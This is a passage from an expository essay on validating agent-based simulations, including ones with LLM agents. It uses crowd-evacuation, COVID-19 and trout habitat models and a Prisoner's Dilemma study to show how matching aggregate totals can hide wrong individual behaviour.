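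The difference came from what agents did in a jam. Social force agents almost stopped and waited their turn, so the crowd kept roughly its original order. In the other two models, agents kept moving whenever they could, and those arriving from behind pushed aside those who had started near the exit. The total evacuation time can't show this difference, because if a jammed door lets out one person per second, 300 people take 300 seconds whether they queue or shove. But the order in which they leave matters a great deal if smoke is filling the far end of the room.

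Viswanathan and colleagues recommend recording times by zone when measuring a real evacuation, but they couldn't do so themselves. Their real-world comparison was a video of children leaving a classroom during the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, from which they could measure only the flow through the door. About three children per second came out while the door was crowded, compared with 2.2 people per second in the social force model and 11.8 in the lattice gas model. The video is therefore good evidence against the lattice gas model with these settings. It is weaker evidence for the social force model, because the researchers didn't know the room's dimensions and believed this model was the only one of the three that anyone had calibrated with real data. The video also doesn't show whether the children left in the order the model predicts.

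### What moves the total

Even a total that responds to every component may respond to some of them very weakly. In *Calibrating parameters of crowd evacuation simulation at strategic, tactical and operational levels*, Milad Haghani and Majid Sarvi measured this for the model whose exit-choice formula appeared earlier. They varied 13 parameters one at a time, from a tenth of the calibrated value to almost double it. Two parameters govern physical movement, and the other 11 govern reaction times, exit choices and changes of exit. The tests used eight crowded layouts with 450 to 1,100 agents. They ran every setting 100 times, for a total of 384,800 runs.

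The friction between people in contact had the largest effect, because it slows the flow through a crowded door. Varying it changed the average total evacuation time from 30 to 105 seconds in one layout and from 40 to 160 seconds in another. The other movement parameter, which sets how strongly agents push towards their preferred speed, had the second-largest effect. Varying most of the decision parameters changed the evacuation time very little by comparison.

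Among the decision parameters, those for changing exits mattered most. Agents' reluctance to abandon their first choice had a noticeable effect in all eight layouts, and in seven of them a moderate level gave the fastest evacuation. This fits what happened in Smyrnakis and Galla's hall, where agents that turned round too often got in each other's way. The best level was often higher than the calibrated one. Haghani and Sarvi conclude that people should be more willing to change exits, but they define a higher value as more reluctance, so the result seems to support the opposite advice.

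The two movement parameters had the most effect on total evacuation time and the least data behind them. Haghani and Sarvi fitted the exit-choice weights to 3,685 choices they observed in experiments, but fitted the movement parameters to only seven total evacuation times, one for each door width. Other combinations of the two movement parameters fitted almost as well, which is an example of equifinality.

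For LLM agents, this means that realistic reasoning may barely change some aggregate outputs. An agent could weigh distances and queues exactly as a person would and change the total evacuation time by only a few seconds, while a wrong flow rate at the door could double it. Inspecting agents is also a poor way to find the larger error. Haghani and Sarvi observe that badly set movement parameters are hard to see, unlike badly set decision parameters, which often make agents move in visibly implausible ways. Reading an agent's rationale wouldn't help either, because the agent doesn't decide the friction in a doorway.

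The result has limits. The same percentage error isn't equally plausible for every parameter, because modellers may know friction to within 20% but have no idea how much people care about queues. The other 12 parameters stayed at their calibrated values, so agents who chose badly could usually correct the mistake by changing exits. All eight layouts were also crowded enough for jams to form. In the two-exit hall from the first section, how people divided between the exits was enough to change the total evacuation time from 700 to 1,050 seconds. On the cruise ship, the slowest passengers took 23 minutes to respond to the alarm and the last tagged passenger reached an assembly station after 27 minutes, so delay may well have mattered more than exit choice. An evaluator needs a sensitivity analysis for the building and the output in question.

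The friction result is a measured example of a claim in Li and Tao's position paper that outcomes often depend more on agents' surroundings than on their conversations. Those surroundings include institutions as well as physical limits, so the same population may behave differently under another voting rule or recommendation algorithm even if nobody's preferences change. Li and Tao add that a simulation made only of agents talking to each other can't properly represent a policy that works by changing the environment. If the fire authority wants to test the effect of a wider door, for example, telling LLM agents that the door is wider may change which exit they choose, but no more of them will get through per second unless a programmer also changes the code for the door.

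### When an LLM chooses the destination

In some simulations, an LLM picks each agent's destination and coded rules move the agent there. The approach behind the NIST tests suits this hybrid design well, because an evaluator can test each half with the other switched off.

To test the movement code, the evaluator replaces the LLM with a fixed list of destinations. The corridor and door tests then run as they would for any coded model, without LLM calls. For validation, the evaluator can compare the flow through a door with measurements of real crowds at doors of the same width. If people's real destinations are known, the list can use them. Galea and colleagues did this in their own simulation of the ship, sending agents to the assembly stations that passengers from the same area had reached. The arrival times therefore tested how the model handled walking and queuing, but not how it would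 choose a destination.

To test the LLM, the evaluator stops the movement, describes a fixed scene in the prompt, asks for a destination many times and counts the answers. Three checks follow from the NIST tests:

- Describe two equally good exits, then swap their labels and the order in which the prompt lists them. The agent's choices shouldn't follow the label or the order.
- Add a stranger who is heading for exit 2. The share of answers that choose exit 2 should rise.
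- State that exit 1 is blocked. The agent should never choose it.

The third check needs many more repetitions for an LLM than for a coded rule that removes blocked exits from the list. If an LLM avoids the blocked exit 100 times out of 100, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 30 people in a crowd of 1,000 would go to a blocked door. Lowering this limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 correct answers without a failure, and the result holds only for the scene and wording tested.

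Passing these checks would still not show that the LLM chooses as people do. Haghani and Sarvi's 3,685 observations would allow a proper comparison, since each records the available exits, their distances and queues, and the person's choice. An evaluator could describe the same situations to the LLM. If it predicts the recorded choices less well than the formula fitted to them, there is little reason to use it for choosing exits. The evaluator can also compare how the LLM and the formula weigh distance against queue length. In the formula, one extra metre counts as much as about 1.8 more people in the queue (0.278 divided by 0.158). To find the LLM's equivalent figure, the evaluator can lengthen one queue in the prompt until the agent picks both exits equally often. However, the people in the data were taking part in an experiment, so even a perfect match might not carry over to a fire.

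The connection between the two halves needs its own tests. The program has to turn the state of the crowd into text and the LLM's reply into a destination. An evaluator can place 40 agents at an exit and check that the prompt reports a queue of 40, then feed the program a fixed reply that names exit 2 and check that the body goes there. How often the program prompts the LLM for a new decision also matters, because changes of exit strongly affected Haghani and Sarvi's results. The programmer sets this interval, but if it is too short, the agents will look indecisive and a reader of their transcripts may blame the LLM.

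Once the parts work, the evaluator can find out which half an aggregate output tests. One way is to replace the LLM with a crude rule, such as always heading for the nearest exit, and leave everything else alone. If the total time hardly changes, its agreement with a real evacuation is no evidence that the LLM chooses as people do. Changing the flow through the doors by 20% while keeping the LLM gives the matching check on the movement code. The likely results depend on the building:

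| Aggregate output | Half that it mainly tests |
| --- | --- |
| Flow through a jammed door | Movement code |
| Total time when every exit has a queue until the end | Movement code, because the combined capacity of the doors sets the time |
| Total time when one exit jams while another stands empty | Both, because the time depends on how people divide and on how fast the jammed exit clears |
| Total time in a nearly empty building | Whichever half decides when people set off, plus walking speed |
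| Share of people who use each exit | LLM, unless the layout leaves only one sensible choice |
| Evacuation time by starting zone, with one exit | Movement code |
| Evacuation time by starting zone, with several exits | Both |
| Number of people who change exits | LLM, together with the coded interval between decisions |

The share of people who use each exit is the most direct population-level test of the LLM's choices, but different ways of choosing can still produce the same share (equifinality). If half of a real crowd used each of two exits, an LLM that always picks the nearest exit could match that figure, and so could one that picks at random. The fixed scenes can distinguish the two, because with one exit 10 metres away and the other 30, the first LLM would choose the nearer exit every time and the second half the time.

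## Comparing aggregates with data: the practice of epidemic modelling

Epidemic modellers can't watch a virus pass from one person to another, whereas evacuation modellers can time one person walking down a corridor. Epidemic modellers can therefore test fewer components of their models separately, and they depend more on comparing the models' totals with counts of cases and deaths.

### From contacts to a case curve

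*Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes an individual-based model of COVID-19 in which every simulated person has a list of contacts. In the model's central calculation, an infectious person has a probability $\beta$ each day of infecting each contact who can still catch the disease. In the simplest version, people have 20 contacts a day on average and $\beta$ is 0.016, so an infectious person infects about 0.32 people a day, or about 2.6 over eight days. The *basic reproduction number*, $R_0$, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and everyone behaves normally. Kerr and colleagues give an $R_0$ of 2.2 to 2.7 for these settings, with infections doubling every four to six days.

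As people recover and become immune, more of an infectious person's contacts can't catch the disease, so the number each case infects, now written $R$, falls. Once $R$ drops below 1, new infections decline, which gives the curve its peak. The more detailed version of Covasim uses a different transmission probability for each kind of contact, from 0.05 a day at home to 0.005 in the wider community.

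The program also gives each infected person a course of illness. In Covasim, the average delays from infection to death add up to about 24 days. If infections double every five days, they grow almost thirtyfold in that time, so a model that matches today's deaths may be badly wrong about today's infections.

To fit the model, a program searches for the parameter values that minimise the total mismatch with the data:

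$$L = \sum_s \sum_t w_s \, f(d_{s,t}, m_{s,t})$$

Here $d_{s,t}$ is the recorded count of type $s$ (cases or deaths, for example) on day $t$, $m_{s,t}$ is the model's count, $f$ measures the gap between them, and $w_s$ is the weight given to each type. Kerr and colleagues warn that many combinations of parameters could have produced the same data. Modellers therefore usually fix most parameters at published values and fit only a few, such as $\beta$. This makes the search manageable, but the fitted parameters can compensate for errors in the fixed ones. If people have 10 contacts a day and the modeller assumes 20, the fitted $\beta$ will be half its true value and the model will produce nearly the same curve.

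Kerr and colleagues' forecast for the Seattle area shows how a good total can hide an error of this kind. They fitted Covasim to data up to 14 November 2020 and predicted that new restrictions, which they assumed would cut transmission by 15%, would stop a rapid rise in cases. Cases did stop rising, but the model predicted too few deaths, probably because it assumed that infections would stay concentrated among younger adults, as they had been over the summer. The actual number of deaths was still within the model's 80% forecast interval.

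### CovidSim and its inputs

The best-known individual-based model of the pandemic is CovidSim. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) used it to compare policies for Great Britain and the United States, and their results influenced the British government's decision to suppress the virus. They based $R_0$ on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and adjusted the arrival of infections from January until the model reproduced the deaths recorded by 14 March. They made assumptions about how people would behave, for example that 70% of households would isolate a sick member and half would quarantine together.

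In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) examined how much such assumptions matter. CovidSim has 940 inputs, but many, such as those for vaccines, had no role in these simulations. With advice from its developers, the researchers tried out 60 and kept 19 for the final analysis. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely. An algorithm chose which combinations of values to run, concentrating on the inputs that changed the results most.

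They ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both combined school and university closures, general social distancing, isolation of cases and household quarantine. In the strict scenario, closures and distancing began when more than 60 new patients a week entered intensive care, and $R_0$ was 2.4. In the loose scenario, the threshold was 400 patients and $R_0$ was 2.6.

*Report 9* gave 8,700 deaths for the strict scenario, and the updated program gave 9,500 with the original inputs. The mean over the new runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times the original figure. Changing only the program's random seeds made much less difference. Repeated runs with the original settings would therefore have given a narrow range of deaths and a false impression of certainty.

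Edeling and colleagues measured relative uncertainty as the standard deviation divided by the mean. By this measure, CovidSim's output was 3.1 times as uncertain as its average input in the strict scenario and twice as uncertain in the loose one. A model that only multiplied eight equally uncertain inputs together would also amplify their uncertainty about threefold, so amplification of this size need not mean that CovidSim is flawed, but it is still a good reason not to publish the output as a single number.

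The researchers also divided the variance in deaths among the inputs. The *first-order Sobol index* of an input is the share of the output's variance that comes from varying that input alone. Three inputs together accounted for about half the variance in the strict scenario and two thirds in the loose one:

| Input | Original value | Range tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contacts in the community under social distancing, as a share of normal | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
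| Delay before a sick person isolates | 1 day | 0.5 to 3.5 days |
| Time between infection and becoming infectious | 4.6 days | 3 to 6 days |

The last of these mattered only early in the epidemic, and the other two describe how people respond to a policy. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, likewise found in a different individual-based model that public uptake of the measures was crucial. In Haghani and Sarvi's evacuation model, by contrast, friction between bodies affected the total far more than most decisions did. Realistic decisions by LLM agents could therefore greatly affect an epidemic total, but CovidSim's output depends on how much people reduce their contacts and how quickly they isolate, whatever their reasons.

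### Why the deaths didn't match

Even with 19 inputs varying, the strict scenario clearly underpredicted British deaths. The loose scenario came closer but still matched them poorly. In both scenarios, the epidemic took off too slowly. Edeling and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty that can contribute to such a mismatch.

*Parametric uncertainty* is uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs, such as the delay before isolation. The 3,000 runs explored only this source of uncertainty.

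*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which processes and equations a model should contain. CovidSim did not explicitly include care homes or hospitals, where a significant share of Britain's infections occurred, and changing the values of its existing inputs could not add them. Uncertainty about an LLM agent's response function is also mostly structural, because no list of inputs contains that function. One way to explore structural uncertainty is to give several teams the same question and combine their projections. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* compared a combined projection with deaths in 84 American counties of about 100,000 people that had stay-at-home orders. The projection's median was 73 deaths, and the middle half of its range ran from 12 to 228. The counties' median was 48, with the middle half between 27 and 71. The combined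 range covered the outcome but was very wide.

*Scenario uncertainty* is uncertainty about the conditions to which the modeller applies the model, which for Edeling and colleagues include the policies in force, the start of the epidemic and $R_0$. They tried setting the intensive-care thresholds from British data, but this barely brought the mean closer to the recorded deaths. They concluded that changing $R_0$ and the starting conditions would do more.

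Edeling and colleagues point out that Ferguson and colleagues did not claim their settings would match deaths in the following months. Ferguson and colleagues also wrote that it was unclear how populations would respond. Their main conclusion was that no single measure would be enough and that governments would have to combine several. Their results support this comparison better than they support any forecast. They tabulated deaths for 20 combinations of $R_0$ and the intensive-care threshold. With all four measures in place, deaths ranged from 5,600 to 48,000, but in every combination there were fewer deaths with this package than with either of the two smaller packages in the table.

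The ranking was less secure when the measures were temporary. A three-month package of case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 cut total deaths by 49%. Adding school and university closures lowered the reduction to 29%, presumably because more people were still susceptible when the measures ended. Compliance assumptions were also fixed across the tabulated combinations. The ranking might have changed if people had obeyed one measure and ignored another, so Zhao and colleagues' doubts about using CovidSim to compare policies are still partly justified.

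### Two populations with the same early curve

A modeller who wants CovidSim to produce more deaths could raise $R_0$, start the epidemic earlier or add care homes. Any of these could improve the fit, but they would have different implications for government policy. The same problem arises with people's behaviour, and the consequences can be large.

Give each person $i$ an activity level $a_i$, which is 1 in normal times, and let the rate of contact between two people be proportional to the product of their levels. If everyone is equally infectious and equally susceptible, then

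$$R = R_0 \times \text{mean of } a_i^2$$

Suppose two populations each have an $R_0$ of 3. In the first, everyone cuts their activity to 0.71 of its usual level. The square of 0.71 is about 0.5, so $R$ falls to about 1.5. In the second, half the people withdraw completely and the rest carry on as before. The mean of the squares is also 0.5, so $R$ is again 1.5. An active person in the second population now meets only half as many people as usual, because the others are at home.

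While few people are immune, cases grow at the same rate in both populations, and a modeller who fits early case counts can't tell which is the real one. The epidemics then diverge. If $z$ is the share of the people exposed to the epidemic who eventually catch the disease, the standard equation for a population that mixes evenly is

$$z = 1 - e^{-Rz}$$

For $R = 1.5$ the solution is 0.58. In the first population everyone is exposed, so 58% catch the disease. In the second, 58% of the active half catch it, or 29% of the population.

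| | Everyone at 0.71 | Half withdraw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R$ at the start | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average activity, compared with normal | 71% | 50% |
| Average number of contacts, compared with normal | 50% | 25% |
| People with no contacts | None | Half |
| Share infected by the time $R$ falls to 1 | 33% | 17% |
| Final share infected | 58% | 29% |
| $R$ if everyone then returns to normal | 1.3 | 2.1 |

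The bottom row matters most to a government planning to lift restrictions. After the first wave, a return to normal life would restart the epidemic in both populations, but much faster in the one where half the people had stayed at home and avoided infection.

A contact survey, in which people report whom they met the day before, would quickly distinguish the two populations. If people normally have 12 contacts a day, everyone in the first population would report about 6. In the second population, half would report about 6 and half would report none. The averages alone (6 and 3) would be enough if the survey were accurate, but the individual answers would also show who had withdrawn.

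Mobility data from phones would help too. If movement is proportional to activity, it falls by 29% in the first population and by 50% in the second, where half the phones never leave home. But movement is only a proxy for contact. In *Designing school reopening in the COVID-19 pre-vaccination period in Bogotá, Colombia*, the modellers had to add 61% more community contacts on top of the increase in mobility to reproduce a rise in transmission around the end of 2020.

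The *household attack rate* is the share of an infected person's household who catch the disease from them. Modellers can use it to test another explanation for the slow growth, that people meet as often as ever but the virus has become less infectious. If so, fewer people would catch it at home too. The rate doesn't measure activity outside the home, but comparing infections across households can distinguish the two populations if families withdraw together, because about half the households would then have almost no infections.

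Blood tests for past infection directly measure the share of people who have been infected. The Bogotá model estimated this share at 31.6% by early November 2020, and blood surveys found 30%, which is good evidence for the model's total number of infections. In the example, though, blood tests would distinguish the populations only after their epidemics had diverged, perhaps too late to inform the decision.

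### An LLM that chooses who still meets

Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models*, use an LLM to model how people change their contacts during an epidemic, the part of an epidemic model that is hardest to observe. Their system, GABLE, starts with diaries in which 650 people in France listed everyone they met on an ordinary day before the pandemic. For each week of the epidemic, the LLM receives a person's age and diary, the restrictions in force and recent epidemic figures. It identifies by number the contacts that would still take place, without giving reasons. Coded rules then remove school contacts during holidays and keep a minimum level of contact at home.

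GABLE averages the answers into a table of contact rates between four age groups: children, adolescents, adults and people aged 65 or over. A conventional epidemic model, which tracks the number of people in each group rather than individuals, uses the table to calculate infections and hospital admissions. When forecasting, GABLE adds those admissions to the next week's prompts, so a worsening epidemic can make the simulated people more cautious.

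Mao and colleagues tested the LLMs GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini. Average contacts fell from 12.7 a day before the pandemic to between 3.2 and 3.7 in the first lockdown. Contact tables that other researchers had derived from mobility data gave 3.4. The agreement is encouraging, but those tables are also estimates. Mao and colleagues had no repeated measurements of people's actual contacts over the period, so they could not check the LLMs' answers directly.

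They next fitted the epidemic model to total hospital admissions from March 2020 to July 2021, using a correcting factor for each of 16 periods that scaled all contacts up or down by the same proportion. Every version finished within 4% of the recorded total, including one that used the pre-pandemic contact table throughout. That version assumed nobody changed whom they met, and it matched the total only because the correcting factors cut contacts to about half. The total therefore couldn't be used to distinguish the LLMs' account of behaviour from one that was plainly false.

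The researchers had kept admissions by age out of the fitting, and these were more informative:

| Source of contacts | Error in total admissions | Error for adults | Error for people 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-pandemic table | About +2% | +24.0% | −10.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | +2.9% | +10.2% | −2.9% |
| Grok 3 mini | Between +2% and +4% | +11.6% | −2.1% |

The results by age group show an error that had cancelled out in the total. They are also evidence in the LLMs' favour, because a uniform correction can't change how contacts are divided between ages. But no source was best for every group, and the mobility-based tables did particularly well for adults and older people.

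GABLE's strongest results are its forecasts. Mao and colleagues made four-week forecasts from each of 13 successive weeks in autumn 2020, using GPT-4o mini and only the data available at the time. They scored them with the weighted interval score, which penalises wide ranges and missed outcomes, so lower is better. GABLE averaged 1,298, against 2,443 for the mobility-based version and 3,047 to 4,148 for three statistical methods that extrapolate past admissions. It only matched the best statistical method one week ahead, and its advantage came at two to four weeks. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 96% of the time.

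The worst errors came just before the second national lockdown because the forecasts assumed that existing restrictions would continue, an example of scenario uncertainty. When the researchers replaced this assumption with the policies France later adopted, the average error was 2.8% at one week and 21.7% at four weeks.

The LLMs' training data may also have included accounts of the French epidemic. The standard prompts left out the name of the disease and the date. Removing the country and the exact figures as well worsened the score slightly, to 1,380, while disclosing everything improved it to 1,241. Recognising the episode therefore seems to have helped little. An LLM given a disguised prompt can still draw on general knowledge about lockdowns from its training, and only a new epidemic could show how well it performs without that knowledge.

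### What better forecasts show about the individuals

The forecasts are good evidence that GABLE's contact tables help predict admissions a few weeks ahead, but weaker evidence that an LLM was needed. The mobility-based version kept contacts fixed for the four weeks of each forecast, whereas GABLE's contacts could respond to rising admissions. A coded rule that cut contacts by some percentage as admissions rose might have given much of the same advantage, but Mao and colleagues didn't include one as a baseline.

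The forecasts show even less about whether the LLM makes individual decisions as people do. One prompt describes a 45-year-old who met eight adults, including two colleagues and two people in shops or other public places. The LLM could keep the colleagues and drop the other two, or do the opposite. The person goes to work in only one of these cases, but the contact table and the forecast are the same in both, because all four contacts count as adults meeting adults and the epidemic model treats every setting alike.

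The averaging also removes the difference between the two populations in the earlier example. If the LLM made half the adults withdraw completely, the table would record only the average for adults, and the epidemic model would treat them all as partly active. Accurate forecasts therefore can't show whether the LLM was right about who withdrew, or whether the same people stayed at home from one week to the next.

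The three LLMs also produced different averages. In the second lockdown, adolescents' contacts fell by 62% with one LLM and by 80% with another, compared with 53% in the mobility-based tables. All three matched total admissions after correction, even though at most one of them can be right about adolescents.

This limits how far a government can rely on GABLE to compare policies. In its simulations, keeping the late-October restrictions instead of imposing the second lockdown led to 46% more admissions over four weeks, and closing schools when other restrictions were about to ease cut adolescents' contacts by 45%. France adopted neither policy, so admissions records cannot confirm these figures. They depend on how people would have changed their contacts, which a survey during a real school closure could measure.

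## Requiring agreement at several levels at once

In the French epidemic model, comparing hospital admissions by age exposed an error that had cancelled out in the total. Ecologists have built a method, *pattern-oriented modelling*, on comparisons of this kind. It tests a model against several observed patterns at once, ideally at different levels, such as how single animals move and how the population changes. The method is ecology's main answer to equifinality. *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) presents it as a strategy for any system of many interacting agents, including financial markets and cities.

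Gallagher, Chudzinska and colleagues distinguish strong patterns from weak ones in *From theory to practice in pattern-oriented modelling*. A strong pattern is usually numerical and points clearly to the process behind it. A weak pattern is often a direction, such as "trout move to the edge of the stream in a flood", and many different models can reproduce it. Several weak patterns together can be as informative as a strong one, because a wrong rule that matches one of them by luck probably won't match them all. If a wrong rule had an even chance of matching each of six unrelated patterns, its chance of matching all six would be 1 in 64. Real patterns are often related, which makes a wrong rule more likely to match them all, so it helps to take patterns from different levels.

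The modeller chooses patterns relevant to the model's purpose and decides what counts as a match. The modeller then writes rival decision rules, runs each one in an otherwise identical model and discards any rule that fails to match a pattern. The model must also match the patterns for the right reason. As plants grow crowded, for example, some die and the survivors get bigger, and the relation between density and average size follows a characteristic line. A programmer could write that line into the model, which would then reproduce it perfectly without simulating any competition. Gallagher and colleagues want the line to emerge from neighbouring plants competing for light and other resources.

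### Three rules for a trout

Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of Habitat-Selection Rules Using an Individual-Based Model*, applied the method to cutthroat trout in a 184-metre stretch of a Californian creek. Their model divides the stream into cells that differ in depth, current, cover and food. Every day each fish moves to the best cell within reach, and larger fish eat before smaller ones. The researchers tried three definitions of "best":

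- Growth: the cell where the fish would gain the most weight today.
- Survival: the cell where the fish is least likely to die today from anything except starvation.
- Expected maturity: the cell that offers the best prospect of living for another 90 days and reaching breeding size.

They calculated expected maturity as

$$EM = S_{hazards} \times S_{food} \times G$$

where $S_{hazards}$ is the chance of surviving predators and other dangers for 90 days, $S_{food}$ is the chance of not starving in that time, and $G$ is the share of breeding size (15 centimetres) that the fish will have reached. Each fish assumes that today's conditions will last for the whole period. Small daily risks matter over 90 days. In one simulated pool, the favourite cell under the growth rule had a daily survival probability of 0.9962, which leaves a 71% chance of surviving 90 days. The favourite cell under expected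 maturity had 0.9999, which leaves 99%.

Before running the tests, Railsback and Harvey took six patterns from studies of real fish.

| Pattern in real fish | Growth | Survival | Expected maturity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The largest fish holds the best feeding place, and the next largest takes over if it goes | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Fish move to the stream's edge in a flood and return afterwards | Pass | Pass | Pass |
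| Young trout use faster water when a larger species competes with them | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Young trout use shallower, faster water when predatory fish are present | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Adults use faster water in warmer seasons | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Fish accept more danger to find food when food becomes scarce | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Under the survival rule, all the fish in the pool crowded into the safest cell and had no reason to compete for places, because in this model one fish's safety doesn't reduce another's. Under the growth rule, young trout ignored predators. Both rules failed the last two patterns because warming the water or cutting the food supply affects every cell alike, so the cell that was best for growth stayed best and the fish didn't move. Under the expected-maturity rule, less food made starvation within 90 days a real danger. When the researchers cut the food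 by two thirds, the four largest of five trout immediately moved to the cell with the most food, even though the daily risk of death there was twice as high.

The flood pattern didn't eliminate any of the rules, while either of the last two patterns would have eliminated both losing rules by itself. A modeller can't easily know beforehand which patterns will be useful, so it makes sense to test more than may be needed.

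A population total might not have shown the difference. In 75-day simulations, the combined weight of year-old trout rose by 8% under the growth rule and 12% under expected maturity, a difference that was not statistically significant over ten runs. Survival of the youngest fish differed more, at 38% under the growth rule, 17% under the survival rule (many starved while avoiding other dangers) and 55% under expected maturity. But Railsback and Harvey had calibrated the model to field data on survival and growth over the same 75 days, so a match with those data would not have been independent evidence.

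The winning rule's perfect score depends partly on judgement. When predators were present, young trout following it moved to shallower water, but the average current they used rose only from 20.5 to 21 centimetres per second. Railsback and Harvey still counted this as a success, explaining that most of the shallow water in the experiment they were imitating was also fast. That is reasonable, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. Expected maturity was also compared with only two other rules, and a fourth might pass all six tests too.

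Realistic individual behaviour didn't guarantee realistic population results either. Railsback, Harvey and colleagues (2002), in *Population-level analysis and validation of an individual-based cutthroat trout model*, reproduced several population patterns but not how much the numbers in each age class varied. They suggest that their site was different, that predation is more random than the model assumes, or that the field researchers misjudged the ages of fish. Only the predation explanation implies a fault in the model, and that fault would not be in the habitat rule. Before discarding a rule because of a failure like this, a modeller therefore needs some confidence in the data and in the rest of the model.

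### Accounts of people, statistics of totals

Social scientists can ask people what they are trying to do, whereas ecologists have to infer it for a trout. In *Sociology and simulation*, Moss and Edmonds (2005) validate a model at two levels. They check the agents against accounts of how individuals behave, which informants who know the setting can provide, and they check the aggregate against the statistical properties of recorded data. They call the combination *cross-validation*, a term that in statistics usually means fitting a model to part of a data set and testing it on the rest.

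The aggregate properties they look for also carry some information about individuals. Many social time series are *leptokurtic*, meaning that very large changes are more common than in a normal distribution, where a daily change of more than four standard deviations would occur about once in 16,000 days. The series also show clustered volatility, in which turbulent periods alternate with calm ones. The sum of many small, independent decisions tends towards a normal distribution, so frequent large swings suggest that people are reacting to each other or to a common shock. Moss and Edmonds find the same features in simulations whose agents are *socially embedded* (they influence each other) and *metastable* (they keep to a habit until the pressure to change is strong enough).

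Both checks are needed because a model can pass either one and fail the other. Informants might recognise every agent in a model where nobody copies a neighbour, but the total would be too smooth. A modeller might produce realistic swings in the total by adding random shocks from outside, but an informant could object that people in this setting follow their neighbours.

### LLM agents as rival rules

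Railsback and Harvey could explain each failure by reading the rule. An LLM agent's decision mechanism lies in opaque model weights, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) points out. An evaluator can still treat each combination of LLM and prompt as a rival rule, include some coded rules for comparison, and discard whatever fails. An evaluator can also test a model that wasn't designed with the patterns in mind, as Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012) did with an existing complex simulation of field voles in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*.

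The Prisoner's Dilemma study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues comes close to requiring agreement at several levels at once. It compared nine LLMs with people and examined the LLM that best matched them at three levels: the cooperation curve, the spread between individuals and the response to neighbours.

Each LLM agent occupied one position in a network. From the second round on, its prompt listed its neighbours' choices and earnings from the previous round. The prompts called the two choices GREEN and BROWN to make the LLM less likely to recognise a famous game and imitate accounts of it in its training data. One network was a grid in which players had four neighbours on average. The other had 604 players, some with two neighbours and others with as many as 16. The researchers also ran a version of each network in which players got new neighbours every round, following the same sequence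 of reshuffles as for the human players.

| Network | People: mean cooperation (standard deviation) | LLM agents: mean cooperation (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% (17.0 points) | 29.1% (6.9 points) |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% (15.8 points) | 31.4% (14.8 points) |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9 points) | 23.8% (4.7 points) |
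| Uneven network, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9 points) | 36.1% (8.9 points) |

On the grid with fixed neighbours, the LLM agents' cooperation curve had roughly the same shape as the human curve and was typically about 10 percentage points away from it. The correlation between the two curves was 0.61, but the correlation between their round-to-round changes was only 0.28. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had picked this LLM, a version of Meta's Llama 4, for its fit on the same grid.

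The other three settings are a better test, since they played no part in the choice. People cooperated about equally on the two fixed networks, and so did the LLM agents. Reshuffling neighbours lowered cooperation among people by about 8 points on both networks, but among LLM agents it lowered cooperation by 5 points on the grid and raised it by 5 on the uneven network. Anyone who had used the simulation to find out whether stable neighbourhoods encourage cooperation would have got the wrong answer for the uneven network. However, the averages seem to come from a single run of each setting, so the reversal needs to be replicated.

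As on the fixed grid, the LLM agents varied far too little when neighbours changed. The researchers compared them with a hypothetical population of identical players who cooperate at random, all with the same probability, set to the human average. They measured how far each population was from the people using the *Wasserstein distance*, which is how far individual cooperation rates would have to move, on average, to turn one population's distribution into the other's. On the fixed uneven network, the LLM agents were 9.1 points from the people and the identical players were 7.4. On the reshuffled grid, the distances were 13.6 and 12.5. The LLM agents were closer only on the reshuffled uneven network, at 10.9 points against 12.6. The comparison slightly favours the identical players because they start with the right average, but they have no strategy, so the LLM agents should easily have come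 closer to the people.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues suggest that chance variation around a common average largely explains the differences between people on the fixed grid, but their figures seem to show the opposite. The identical players differed from the people there by 8.5 points, half the human standard deviation.

The strictest comparison was of *conditional cooperation*, the part of a player's response function that gives the probability of cooperating based on how many neighbours cooperated in the last round and what the player did then. Among people on fixed networks, this probability changed roughly linearly with the number of cooperating neighbours, with separate lines for players who had just cooperated and those who had just defected. The LLM agents' probabilities often weren't linear. On the fixed grid, they typically differed from the human ones by 40 percentage points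 after cooperation and 24 after defection, and the slope after defection was in the opposite direction. Twenty repeated runs gave consistent curves, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the mismatch.

### How wrong responses can give the right curve

It may seem odd that agents can be 40 points off in a common situation and still produce a recognisable total. A simplified model shows how. Ignore the neighbours, and suppose that a player cooperates with probability $p_C$ after cooperating and $p_D$ after defecting. Cooperation then settles at

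$$c = \frac{p_D}{1 - p_C + p_D}$$

Suppose players cooperate with probability $p_C$ after cooperating and $p_D$ after defecting. If $p_C$ is 0.6 and $p_D$ is 0.2, a third of moves are cooperative. The same is true if $p_C$ is 0.2 and $p_D$ is 0.4. Players in the first population tend to repeat their last move, while those in the second often switch after cooperating. If a reward for loyalty adds 0.2 to $p_C$ in both, cooperation rises to 50% in the first population but only to 40% in the second. The matching totals did not show that the populations would respond differently, but a record of one player's moves over a few dozen rounds probably would have.

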